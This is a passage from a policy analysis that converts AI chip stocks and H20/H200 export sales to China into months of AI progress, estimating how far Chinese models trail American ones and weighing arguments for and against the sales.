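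That is close to the base case, even though it uses neither ECI scores nor the earlier efficiency estimates. The match is partly luck. Two model families are very little evidence, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks. The gains also flattened somewhat for the largest models, though this was partly due to how Meta divided compute between model size and data. If the response at the frontier were 0.35% rather than 0.45%, ten times the compute would be worth about 8 months.

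The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* reports a steeper relationship. At the same seven-month doubling time, a fivefold increase in task length is worth about 16 months of progress. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.73. If it combines older and newer models, as seems likely, it also counts gains from better methods as gains from compute. Dividing by compute growth alone does the same, which would explain why the two results are so close.

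### If the frontier changes speed

How many months of frontier progress an infusion of chips is worth depends on how fast the frontier is moving. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and attributes roughly 80% of the speedup to AI that helps researchers, though with substantial uncertainty. When METR includes other companies' models, the speedup is smaller, at 1.4 times the earlier pace.

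If the frontier moved twice as fast as in the base case, ln G would double and a tenfold increase in compute would be worth about 5 months of frontier progress. At 1.4 times the pace, it would be worth about 7. But a restricted country without equally good AI assistants might not speed up. In that case, the extra compute would still let it reach each capability about 10 months sooner, although the leader, at twice the base-case pace, would cover the same distance in 5. The formula gives the same number of months for both countries only while their effective compute grows at the same rate.

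The derivation also assumes that the chips are usable from the first day. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of them takes about half a year. If a shipment that raises the country's compute tenfold becomes usable after six months, a capability that the country would otherwise have reached in month 12 can't arrive before month 6, so the gain is at most 6 months. The full 10-month gain applies only to capabilities that were more than 16 months away, and only if the country's stock is still ten times what it would have been without the shipment. After a single shipment, that multiple shrinks as the rest of the stock grows.

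### Rules of thumb

The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years of progress, or half to one generation of models, where one generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. He includes no calculation for this rule. According to a note, this part of the essay comes mostly from personal conversations and resembles the conclusions of the writers Nathan Barnard and Dean Ball.

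The rule has no published derivation, so we can only work out what growth rate it implies. A tenfold advantage is worth one year if G is 10 and two years if G is about 3.2. With fivefold annual growth in compute alone, it is worth 17 months, close to the middle of the one-to-two-year range, while the base case falls just below that range. Alexander also says that a model generation takes two years and requires 10 to 100 times as much compute. Two years of fivefold growth gives a 25-fold increase, which is within those bounds, but two years at G = 15 gives a 225-fold increase, which is above them. He therefore seems to mean physical compute.

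This is a little odd given Alexander's view that most advances in one country quickly reach the other. If the follower gets the leader's new methods as they appear, those methods help it catch up, so the denominator should include efficiency growth. On his premises, a tenfold advantage should be worth about 10 months.

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, estimated that the United States had five times as much compute as China, but expected China to trail by only three to six months through 2028. It expected a small gap because, in its scenario, China concentrates 10% of the world's AI compute in a single project, while the leading American project has 15–20%. The relevant ratio is therefore 1.5 to 2. Comparing projects instead of countries can change the estimate more than the choice of G does. In the base case, a fivefold ratio is worth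 7 months and a twofold ratio is worth 3.

Anthropic claims in a paper that action against chip smuggling, the use of data centres abroad and unauthorised distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper shows no calculation for this lead, though it cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

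| Source | Compute ratio | Stated lead | Base case, G = 15 | Compute growth alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 | 12–24 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| AI Futures Project | 1.5–2 | 3–6 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Anthropic | 11 | 12–24 | 11 | 18 |

All three fit the longer version of the formula better, but they support it only weakly because none of them derived the lead from the ratio. Anthropic's figure also depends on less distillation, and the AI Futures Project's scenario includes the theft of algorithms and finished models. The rules show what well-informed people find plausible, but a government that relies on them should know that they give about one and a half times as many months of progress for the same extra chips as the base case does.

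### Published models

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, comes closer to an explicit model of what compute is worth in months. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies how long two rival countries could sustain an agreement to pause AI development, rather than chip exports. The trailing country advances through its own research and by absorbing what the leader knows:

monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

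With the calibrated δ of about 0.11, copying closes around a tenth of the gap each month. Research speeds up with the square root of compute and also as models become more capable. Gan starts the follower six months behind, assumes the leader stops advancing, and calculates how long the follower needs to catch up. It takes 12.0 months, or 4.4 if the follower has as much compute as the leader, a difference of 7.6 months.

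This is not an estimate of what a shipment is worth. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12 months from an existing scenario and fitted the model to them, so only the 4.4 months is a result. The increase in compute is also very large. The follower's own research initially runs at about 13% of the leader's speed, and if compute alone explained the difference, the follower would need 58 times as much to match the leader under the square-root rule. By the formula, a 58-fold increase is worth 18 months in the base case. Gan's figure has to be lower, because a follower that needs 12 months to reach a fixed target can't save more than 12.

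Whitfill and colleagues provide a more general web application that converts any path of compute growth into a path of time horizons. In their data for OpenAI, research compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. Ten times the research compute would therefore eventually give a time horizon ten times longer, which is about 23 months of progress at a seven-month doubling time. This is more than the 17 months in the table because OpenAI's research compute grew more slowly than the fivefold annual growth in compute for frontier training runs. Estimates that divide by compute growth alone can therefore differ by half a year, depending on which kind of compute they use.

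Studies of chip exports tend to measure their effects in units other than months of progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates how much H200 sales would shrink the ratio of American to Chinese compute produced in 2026. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the percentage by which those sales would raise China's projected processing power.

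Putting the ratio of yearly additions into the formula would exaggerate the gain, because it leaves out the chips the country already has. Suppose a country starts the year with 2 million H100e and would add 1 million, but exports raise the addition to 3 million. Its stock at the end of the year is then 5 million instead of 3 million, a compute multiple of 1.67, which is worth 2.3 months in the base case. Using the threefold increase in additions would give 4.9 months.

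## How far Chinese models trail, and why the lag is shorter than the chip gap suggests

If compute determines capability, as the base case assumes, the gap between American and Chinese chip stocks should explain how far Chinese models trail American ones. Comparing the chip gap with the lag is therefore a rough test of the conversion from chips to months of progress.

### Reading the lag from capability scores

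A Chinese model's lag on the ECI is the time between its release and the release of the first American model to score at least as high. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scores 144.6 in a table from Epoch AI. The first American models to score higher were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released on 16 April 2025, so DeepSeek was seven and a half months behind.

The measured lag depends on the date, because developers release models in steps. Alibaba reached 145.3 with a Qwen3 model on 25 July 2025, little more than three months after o3. No Chinese model in the table had clearly beaten that score by December, so the lag had more than doubled. The scores are also uncertain. The 90% interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, which would put it between about five months and nearly a year behind.

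Another way to estimate the lag is to divide the difference in scores by how fast the frontier score rises. The best American model in December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0, which was 8.7 points higher than the best Chinese model. At 14 points a year, that difference again equals a lag of seven and a half months.

Averages over several years are more reliable. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The three-month estimate for Qwen3 is slightly below that range, which recalculated scores might explain.

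All of these are what *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, calls the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach today's best score. The two are equal only if the follower progresses as fast as the leader did.

### Other measurements

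More recent estimates are mostly between four and eight months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3, a model by the Beijing company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed also cites a Mozilla estimate of three to six months. The article projects a lag of up to nine months if chip controls tighten and there is a crackdown on distillation, but this is a projection and doesn't belong in an average of measured lags.

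The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cyber tasks, a narrower measure than the ECI. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max reshape the global AI landscape*, AISI found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI placed the model level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. The Decoder suspects the agency has a political agenda.

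Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but the comparison is between open and closed models, not countries. At the usual 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months, so the two methods of measuring the lag differ here by almost three months. The frontier must have moved faster than its trend during that period.

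Gaps in percent are harder to interpret. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* takes its figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 10% to 15% over the previous year. The gap of 8.7 ECI points in December 2025 was also about 6% of the American score, and it corresponded to a lag of seven and a half months.

Sources also disagree on the trend. CAISI sees the gap widening, the AISI results suggest that it has narrowed, and the Artificial Analysis index shows it holding fairly steady. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that open models take half as long to catch up with each generation, but also that the gap moves in cycles, as a leader jumps ahead and others work out what it did. A measurement of the gap can therefore go out of date quickly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on the Artificial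 Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### What the measurements may miss

Training for particular benchmarks distorts the measured lag only if Chinese developers do more of it than American ones. Z.ai has a strong reason to do it because its public benchmark results directly affect its share price, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. But Interconnects also describes the practice as standard across many laboratories, which often buy training data for the benchmarks they trail on.

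There is some evidence that the Chinese scores are more inflated. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was only about two months old, but in CAISI's private tests V4 Pro lagged by eight months. A comment on the forum post *How far behind are open models* cites a result from METR, whose tests are less common training targets. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from November 2025, had a time horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. That is a lag of more than eight months, compared with a little under seven based on Kimi K2's ECI score. Adding one or two months to the lag is a plausible correction for inflated scores, though it rests on very few models.

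Comparing release dates may also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. It adds two months to account for this, which would raise the average lag to nine months. The two months are a personal estimate, but adjusting the lag upward seems right.

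### The lag that the chip gap implies

Epoch AI calculates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. IFP puts the ratio at about 16 to 1, according to ChinaTalk. The two differ partly because Epoch AI compares countries by where the chips are located, while IFP compares the top laboratories and includes chips that Chinese ones rent abroad. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, gives a ratio of about 50 to 1 for the compute that each country produces. That ratio is a poor guide to usable compute, because much of China's comes from American chips.

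The formula for months gained also gives the lag between two countries that have the same methods at the same time and whose compute grows at the same rate. The compute multiple k is then the ratio of their compute. With G = 15, a ratio of 7.2 gives a lag of 8.7 months, and a ratio of 16 gives 12.3 months. IFP's own conversion, based on how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past, gives about 13 months for the same ratio of 16.

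Both predictions exceed the observed average lag of seven months, the first by less than two months and the second by more than five. If ChinaTalk's correction for release dates is right, the first prediction is almost exactly right. No reasonable correction of the scores alone would comfortably close the gap for the second. In the base case, a seven-month lag corresponds to a ratio of about 5 to 1.

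The AI Futures Project estimated the same 5 to 1 ratio for 2024, with 75% of advanced chips in the United States and 15% in China. An average lag since 2023 should arguably be compared with a chip ratio from those years rather than one from 2026. If the ratio has tripled since then, the lag should now be growing by several months. But the two ratios don't establish a trend, because the older one compares countries and the 16 to 1 ratio compares laboratories.

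### Whose compute to count

Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are close behind because of loopholes in the export controls and distillation. The loopholes also affect the ratio, because Epoch AI's national shares come largely from customs records, which can miss smuggled chips. If the records missed all of the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate, about a third of China's total, China's true share would be closer to 15%. The ratio would fall to 4.8 and the predicted lag to seven months.

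Rented chips could have the same effect. About 18% of the compute in Epoch AI's count is outside both countries, and 80,000 Hours reports that most of the compute Chinese firms rent abroad is in Southeast Asia, mainly Malaysia and Singapore. If Chinese firms rented 5% of the world total, the ratio would again be 4.8. Firms use rented chips to train models as well as to run them. Moonshot, for example, trains its models on rented compute and prefers providers abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

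However, a count that adds the chips Chinese companies use abroad must also add the chips American companies own abroad. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, wherever it is, and that leaves out other American owners. Missing chips are therefore a good explanation for a small mismatch with the 7-to-1 count, but not for the mismatch with the 16-to-1 count, which already includes rented chips.

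National totals also don't show how chips are divided among laboratories. Laboratories compete individually, so a country with fewer chips could keep up by concentrating them. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. OpenAI therefore had at least 5 times as much compute as DeepSeek, and Google about 15 times as much, although Google doesn't use all of its compute for AI. For ratios of 5 to 15, the formula predicts a lag of 7 to 12 months. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), combined, according to Epoch AI. Comparing individual laboratories instead of countries therefore lengthens the predicted lag more often than it shortens it.

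China could get closer in future by concentrating its compute in one project. A single national project with 10% of the world's compute would have ten times as much as DeepSeek had in this estimate. In the base case, that tenfold increase would gain China 10 months without it having to import any chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China begins pooling its compute in 2026, but there is little sign of this. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all continued to develop their own flagship models.

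Such a project would also take chips away from everything else. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim compares AI compute to factory equipment. A country with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but not in the same volume, so he thinks controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. The ECI measures only flagship models, so the observed lag may understate how far behind China is in using AI.

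The same reasoning applies within a laboratory. Suppose an American developer has 16 times the compute of a Chinese competitor and uses half of it for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, while the competitor uses 80%. The American developer then has only 10 times as much research compute, and the predicted lag falls from 12.3 to 10.2 months. The 80% is hypothetical, but a difference of this kind could explain part of the mismatch. Heim forecast that China would match American models during 2025, but it ended the year more than seven months behind on the ECI.

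### Copied methods and the speed of catching up

The base case already includes the spread of algorithms, so that spread can't explain a lag shorter than the base case predicts. By using the full G of 15, the formula assumes that the follower has every new method as soon as the leader does. If methods didn't spread and the follower improved its own at the same rate as the leader, it would need to start with equally good methods to get the same lag. To shorten the lag further, Chinese developers would have to be more efficient than American ones.

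ChinaTalk finds that unlikely, because American laboratories can run more experiments and Chinese innovations reach them too. A surplus of researchers doesn't seem to make up the difference either. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

But a follower can be more efficient at reaching an old level without being better at advancing the frontier. DeepSeek's updated R1 model of May 2025 matched the ECI score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only about an eighth as much training compute. This is the difference between efficiency at the frontier and catch-up algorithmic progress, for which MIRI's estimates are 16-fold to 60-fold a year. With compute growth of fivefold, G becomes 80 or 300 instead of 15:

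| Compute ratio | Base case, G = 15 | 16× catch-up, G = 80 | 60× catch-up, G = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 (7.2 with extra Chinese chips) | 7.0 months | 4.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 7.2 (Epoch AI) | 8.7 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| 16 (IFP) | 12.3 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

At a ratio of 16 to 1, the catch-up rates reduce the predicted lag to about six to eight months, which matches most measurements. At 7 to 1, they reduce it to four to five months, somewhat shorter than those measurements show. The measurements therefore fit either the higher ratio with the faster catch-up rates or the lower ratio with the base case.

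Distillation could also explain why the observed lag is shorter than a 16-to-1 chip gap suggests. IFP estimates that it recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the lag could almost double without it, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But subtracting those 6.5 months from a lag calculated with the catch-up rate would count some of the benefit twice, because the rate comes from MIRI's data, which include distilled models. It would also leave Chinese models level with the frontier or at most about a month behind.

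The catch-up rate is also a somewhat circular explanation of the short lag, because it describes how quickly followers have reached known levels. Early models that wasted compute may also inflate the rate. A commenter on the MIRI post attributes its result mainly to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, and expects that excluding them would bring the estimate close to the earlier, lower ones.

How much China would gain from additional chips depends on which explanation is right. If faster catch-up accounts for the short lag, doubling China's compute gains it only 1.5 to 1.9 months. If the cause is uncounted chips, or if distillation shortens the lag by a fixed number of months however many chips China has, the doubling still gains it 3.1 months.

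## What H20 and H200 sales to China would add

The H20 and H200 sales that Washington has approved would fall well short of doubling China's compute. A doubling would gain the country one and a half to three months of AI progress, so China as a whole would gain less than that from these sales, though a single laboratory could gain more.

### The two chips

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its controls in October 2023. The H20 is a Hopper chip like the H100 and H200, but it is much slower at arithmetic. It reaches 296 teraFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, compared with 1,979 for the H200, so one H20 counts as 0.15 H100e. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) describes the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20, though the speeds it lists give a ratio of 6.7. The H20 still has fast memory, which makes it more useful for inference than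 its H100e figure suggests.

The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. It is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but a buyer can partly make up for its lower speed by buying more chips. IFP estimates that an H200 cluster costs about 50% more than a Blackwell cluster with the same 8-bit training performance. The cost gap would be much larger if developers learned to train models mainly with 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips can process directly but the H200 can't.

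Chinese buyers have no domestic chip as good as the H200. On paper, the H200 is 32% faster at arithmetic than Huawei's Ascend 910C and has 50% more memory bandwidth. The gap is probably larger in practice, since CFR reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100.

### What the two governments have allowed

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025. By then, Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion worth, or around 220,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US Commerce Department then imposed a licence requirement, but in July the government said it would allow sales again. In September, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, so the reversal led to few new sales.

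On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would also allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect in January 2026 with a rule that also covers AMD's MI325X. BIS previously refused licences for such chips by default, and now reviews each application individually.

The rule limits shipments of a chip to China to half the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Exporters must certify that their sales won't delay American orders or use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, which incur a 25% tariff when they enter the country on their way to China. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), licensees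 must also identify the final users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. IAPS considers such promises nearly impossible to verify once the chips are in China.

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered over two million H200s by January, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Nvidia made roughly 250,000 more, paused production in early March while it waited for Beijing's permission, and announced a restart later that month.

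Beijing never approved large imports. About 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained around 10,000, and smaller quantities came in through intermediaries. CNA also cites a July report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total for training models, but wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference.

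On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Financial Express. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that would pay for at most 90,000 H200s. Most of the chips in Hong Kong must therefore have been sold in other quarters, or shipped but not yet recorded as sales.

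### How many chips the rule would allow

The cap depends on how many H200s American customers have received, a number Nvidia doesn't publish. IFP starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. It assumes that about half were H200s and that 75% of those went to the United States. Half of the American quantity is then

2.1 million × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 787,500

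The same calculation for AMD's chip adds about 29,600, for a total of roughly 817,000. IFP puts the cap at about a million because the sales data may be incomplete. The even split between H100s and H200s is a rough assumption. If H200s made up 60% of the sales, the H200 cap alone would be about 970,000.

IAPS estimates about 890,000 chips, based on slightly less than two million American sales. This is close to the middle of IFP's range, and the calculations below use it. Each chip counts as one H100e, which slightly understates the compute of the few AMD chips.

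The 890,000 chips would be a one-time addition to China's stock, because the cap covers all shipments since a product's first sale in the United States. The cap could grow only if American customers bought more H200s, and they have mostly switched to newer chips. Nvidia's recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

Earlier estimates assumed larger sales. CFR considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, more than three times what the cap allows. IFP modelled exports with no limit on quantity. In its most cautious export scenarios, China buys about the same share of Nvidia's output as before the controls, adjusted for the H200's lower value for money. In the most aggressive ones, other American chip companies also sell to China on a large scale.

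IFP measures the effect as the ratio of American to Chinese compute produced in 2026. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much compute as China. The low figure counts Blackwell chips by their 8-bit speed and the high figure by their 4-bit speed. Unlimited H200 exports would reduce the ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7, according to the report's summary. The body of the report gives two ranges, 1.3 to 4.0 and 2.1 to 6.7, depending on how much American companies use 4-bit arithmetic. The difference between 1.2 and 1.3 at the low end matters less than the assumed volume of exports.

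Under the cap, the ratio would fall much less. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which provides most of the H200 report's assumptions, puts China's 2026 production at the equivalent of 167,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or about 630,000 H100e at IFP's conversion rate. Adding 890,000 H100e would multiply China's new compute by 2.4 and reduce the American advantage from 21–49 times to about 9–20 times, assuming that the exports don't reduce American supply.

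### How much compute China already has

Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100e. If that is a third of China's compute, the chips inside China totaled about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches a similar number by adding up the sources separately, and it also estimates how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad:

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
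|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

About 1.8 million of the 2.8 million total is inside China. The legal imports include nearly 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 H100e. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute needed to train and run China's models, also came to about 2.8 million. This gives the total some support, but ChinaTalk claims only that its estimate is the right order of magnitude.

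Smuggling is one of the least certain parts of the count. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That many chips would have supplied about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, though CNAS's range for that share is 1% to 40%. The estimate covers smuggling under the old controls, so it can't be compared with the forecasts of legal H200 sales.

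Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many diverted chips reached China. It first added up allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Adjusting for undetected cases and for chips that may never have reached China gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the volume each one handled, a method adapted from CNAS, and got 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Across that interval, with the other sources unchanged, China's stock would range from 1.6 to 2.9 million.

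Other figures support a stock of about 2 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That is slightly more than 1 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100e, and adding smuggled chips raises it to about 1.7 million. This count leaves out Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei, which could account for the remaining difference. A reader of the ChinaTalk article also cites a Chinese official's claim of 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100s if the official was counting 16-bit operations. The 10% share for China that Epoch AI published in October 2026 gives 2 million H100e when applied to the world total at the end of 2025.

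China's stock has grown since then. If China produced 630,000 H100e domestically in 2026, as IFP estimates, and smuggled in as much as in 2025 (480,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate), it would end the year with about 3.1 million H100e even without any H200s. This projection is rough because police operations have disrupted several smuggling networks and domestic production is uncertain.

### What the chips are worth in months

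The table shows how much 890,000 additional H200s are worth for different starting amounts, and includes an example of one laboratory that receives 100,000. The base case again assumes 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, and the last column assumes 100-fold growth.

| Compute counted | Without H200s (H100e) | With H200s (H100e) | Multiple | Base case | Fast catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
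| National stock, end of 2025 | 2.0 million | 2.9 million | 1.45 | 1.6 months | 1.0 month |
| National stock plus rented chips | 2.8 million | 3.7 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| One year's domestic output, low estimate | 235,000 | 1.1 million | 4.8 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| One year's domestic output, IFP average | 630,000 | 1.5 million | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| One laboratory | 50,000 | 150,000 | 3 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

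The national chip stock is the right starting point for a government that wants to know how much sooner China would reach a given capability. The total should also include rented chips, as long as Chinese developers keep renting them. Including them reduces the gain from 1.6 months to 1.2.

Errors in the stock estimate change the gain fairly little. Across Epoch AI's whole interval for smuggling, the base-case gain from 890,000 H200s ranges from 1.2 to 1.9 months. Chinese chips may also perform worse than their specifications suggest. If all of them fell short by as much as the 910C did in DeepSeek's tests, the national stock would be about 1.8 million and the gain would be 1.8 months.

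IFP states that the rule could give Chinese laboratories access to about four times as much compute as China could produce in 2026. Comparing the shipment with a year's domestic output shows how much of China's production shortfall the imports would cover, which is useful for judging its dependence on foreign chips. The fourfold ratio corresponds to seven months, but China would gain that much AI progress only if it began the year with no chips.

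The ratio also depends heavily on the production forecast. A ratio of nearly four implies that China makes about 250,000 H100e in 2026. IFP had earlier collected forecasts for Huawei ranging from 62,000 B300-equivalents (SemiAnalysis) to 160,000 (Bloomberg), or about 235,000 to 610,000 H100e. IFP's average of 630,000 H100e is higher than either because it adds 50% for other Chinese chipmakers. With that average, the H200s would provide 1.4 times as much compute as domestic production.

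IAPS concludes that the H200s would raise China's total processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 baseline. For 890,000 chips to add that much, the baseline could be at most about 356,000 H100e, which is less than a fifth of China's end-2025 stock. That baseline would match a year's domestic output if Huawei meets the lowest forecast and other Chinese makers add half as much. The 250% is therefore probably an increase in China's yearly supply, although IAPS refers to total processing power. The H200s would increase the end-2025 stock by 45%.

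The gain depends heavily on who receives the chips. A developer that goes from 50,000 chips to 150,000 gains almost five months in the base case, if it uses the new chips the same way as the old ones. The 890,000 chips would be enough to do this for almost nine such laboratories, which together would have started with fewer than 450,000 H100e, less than a quarter of the national stock. Other companies, cloud providers and government users would hold the rest of that stock. The leading laboratories could therefore gain almost five months while the country as a whole gains 1.6 months.

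If a leading Chinese developer could rent any chip in the country, its capability would depend on the national stock, and an extra shipment would help it only by adding to that stock. Developers can't normally do that, so the gain in China's best models could exceed 1.6 months if the H200s went mainly to its strongest laboratories. The American government has approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which suggests that the chips would be fairly concentrated. But these companies would use some of the chips to serve their enormous numbers of users.

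The split between research and inference has a similar effect. If Chinese developers used half of their 2 million H100e for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, and added every H200 to that half, their research compute would rise from 1 million to 1.89 million H100e, a gain of 2.8 months. This is probably the most the country as a whole could gain under the cap in the base case. Beijing reportedly prefers to see H200s used for training, which makes this scenario more plausible.

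The gains have been tiny at the quantities Beijing has allowed. If between five and ten companies each received 10,000 chips, China's compute rose by 2.5% to 5%, worth three to seven days of progress. Even the reported upper limit of 200,000 chips would be worth less than two weeks, or 3.5 weeks if all went to research. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have been worth about 1.2 months at the end of 2025, but would be worth only 0.8 months at the end of 2026, when the stock is projected to be 3.1 million.

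The H20 also adds little by this measure. The H20s China bought before April 2025 give about half a month of AI progress to a country that otherwise has 1.8 million H100e. If Nvidia sold China 890,000 H20s instead of the same number of H200s, they would add about 130,000 H100e and gain China nine days.

Much larger sales, such as CFR's hypothetical three million H200s, would multiply China's end-2025 stock by 2.5 and gain it about four months in the base case. The cap on sales therefore matters more than the decision to allow the H200 at all.

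### Would the sales add to China's supply?

The estimates above assume that China gets every H200 in addition to the chips it would have had anyway. China would gain less if the sales reduced Huawei's output. The main argument for allowing the sales is that they could slow China's chip industry in this way while earning revenue for American companies.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this case in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*. Sales divert money from Chinese chipmakers to American ones, which can spend it on research into better chips. They also keep Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Developers who had to rewrite their software for Huawei's platform might not return. In ITIF's view, Beijing's ban on the H20 in September 2025 shows that the earlier American restrictions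 gave China the protected market it wanted.

The administration makes a similar argument. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, said in January 2026 that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", Financial Express reports. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had lobbied for the change, arguing that keeping American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, which could still be correct.

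IFP and CFR reply that Huawei can't make enough chips to satisfy Chinese demand. A company that can sell everything it makes doesn't lose output when some customers buy elsewhere. IFP calculates that China's own production of high-bandwidth memory in 2026 would be enough for only 275,000 Ascend 910Cs. It also cites estimates that just 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI processors come out of the factory in working order. CFR finds that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, a deliberately generous assumption, they would provide only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's output. Epoch AI similarly puts Huawei below 4% and identifies memory as the main bottleneck.

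ITIF points out that comparing individual chips understates Huawei's capabilities, because Huawei connects hundreds or thousands of them into large systems. Its CloudMatrix system combines 384 Ascend 910Cs, compared with 72 processors in the competing Nvidia system. This is a good reply to claims about chip quality, but it doesn't address the shortage, because a system with more chips uses up Huawei's limited production faster.

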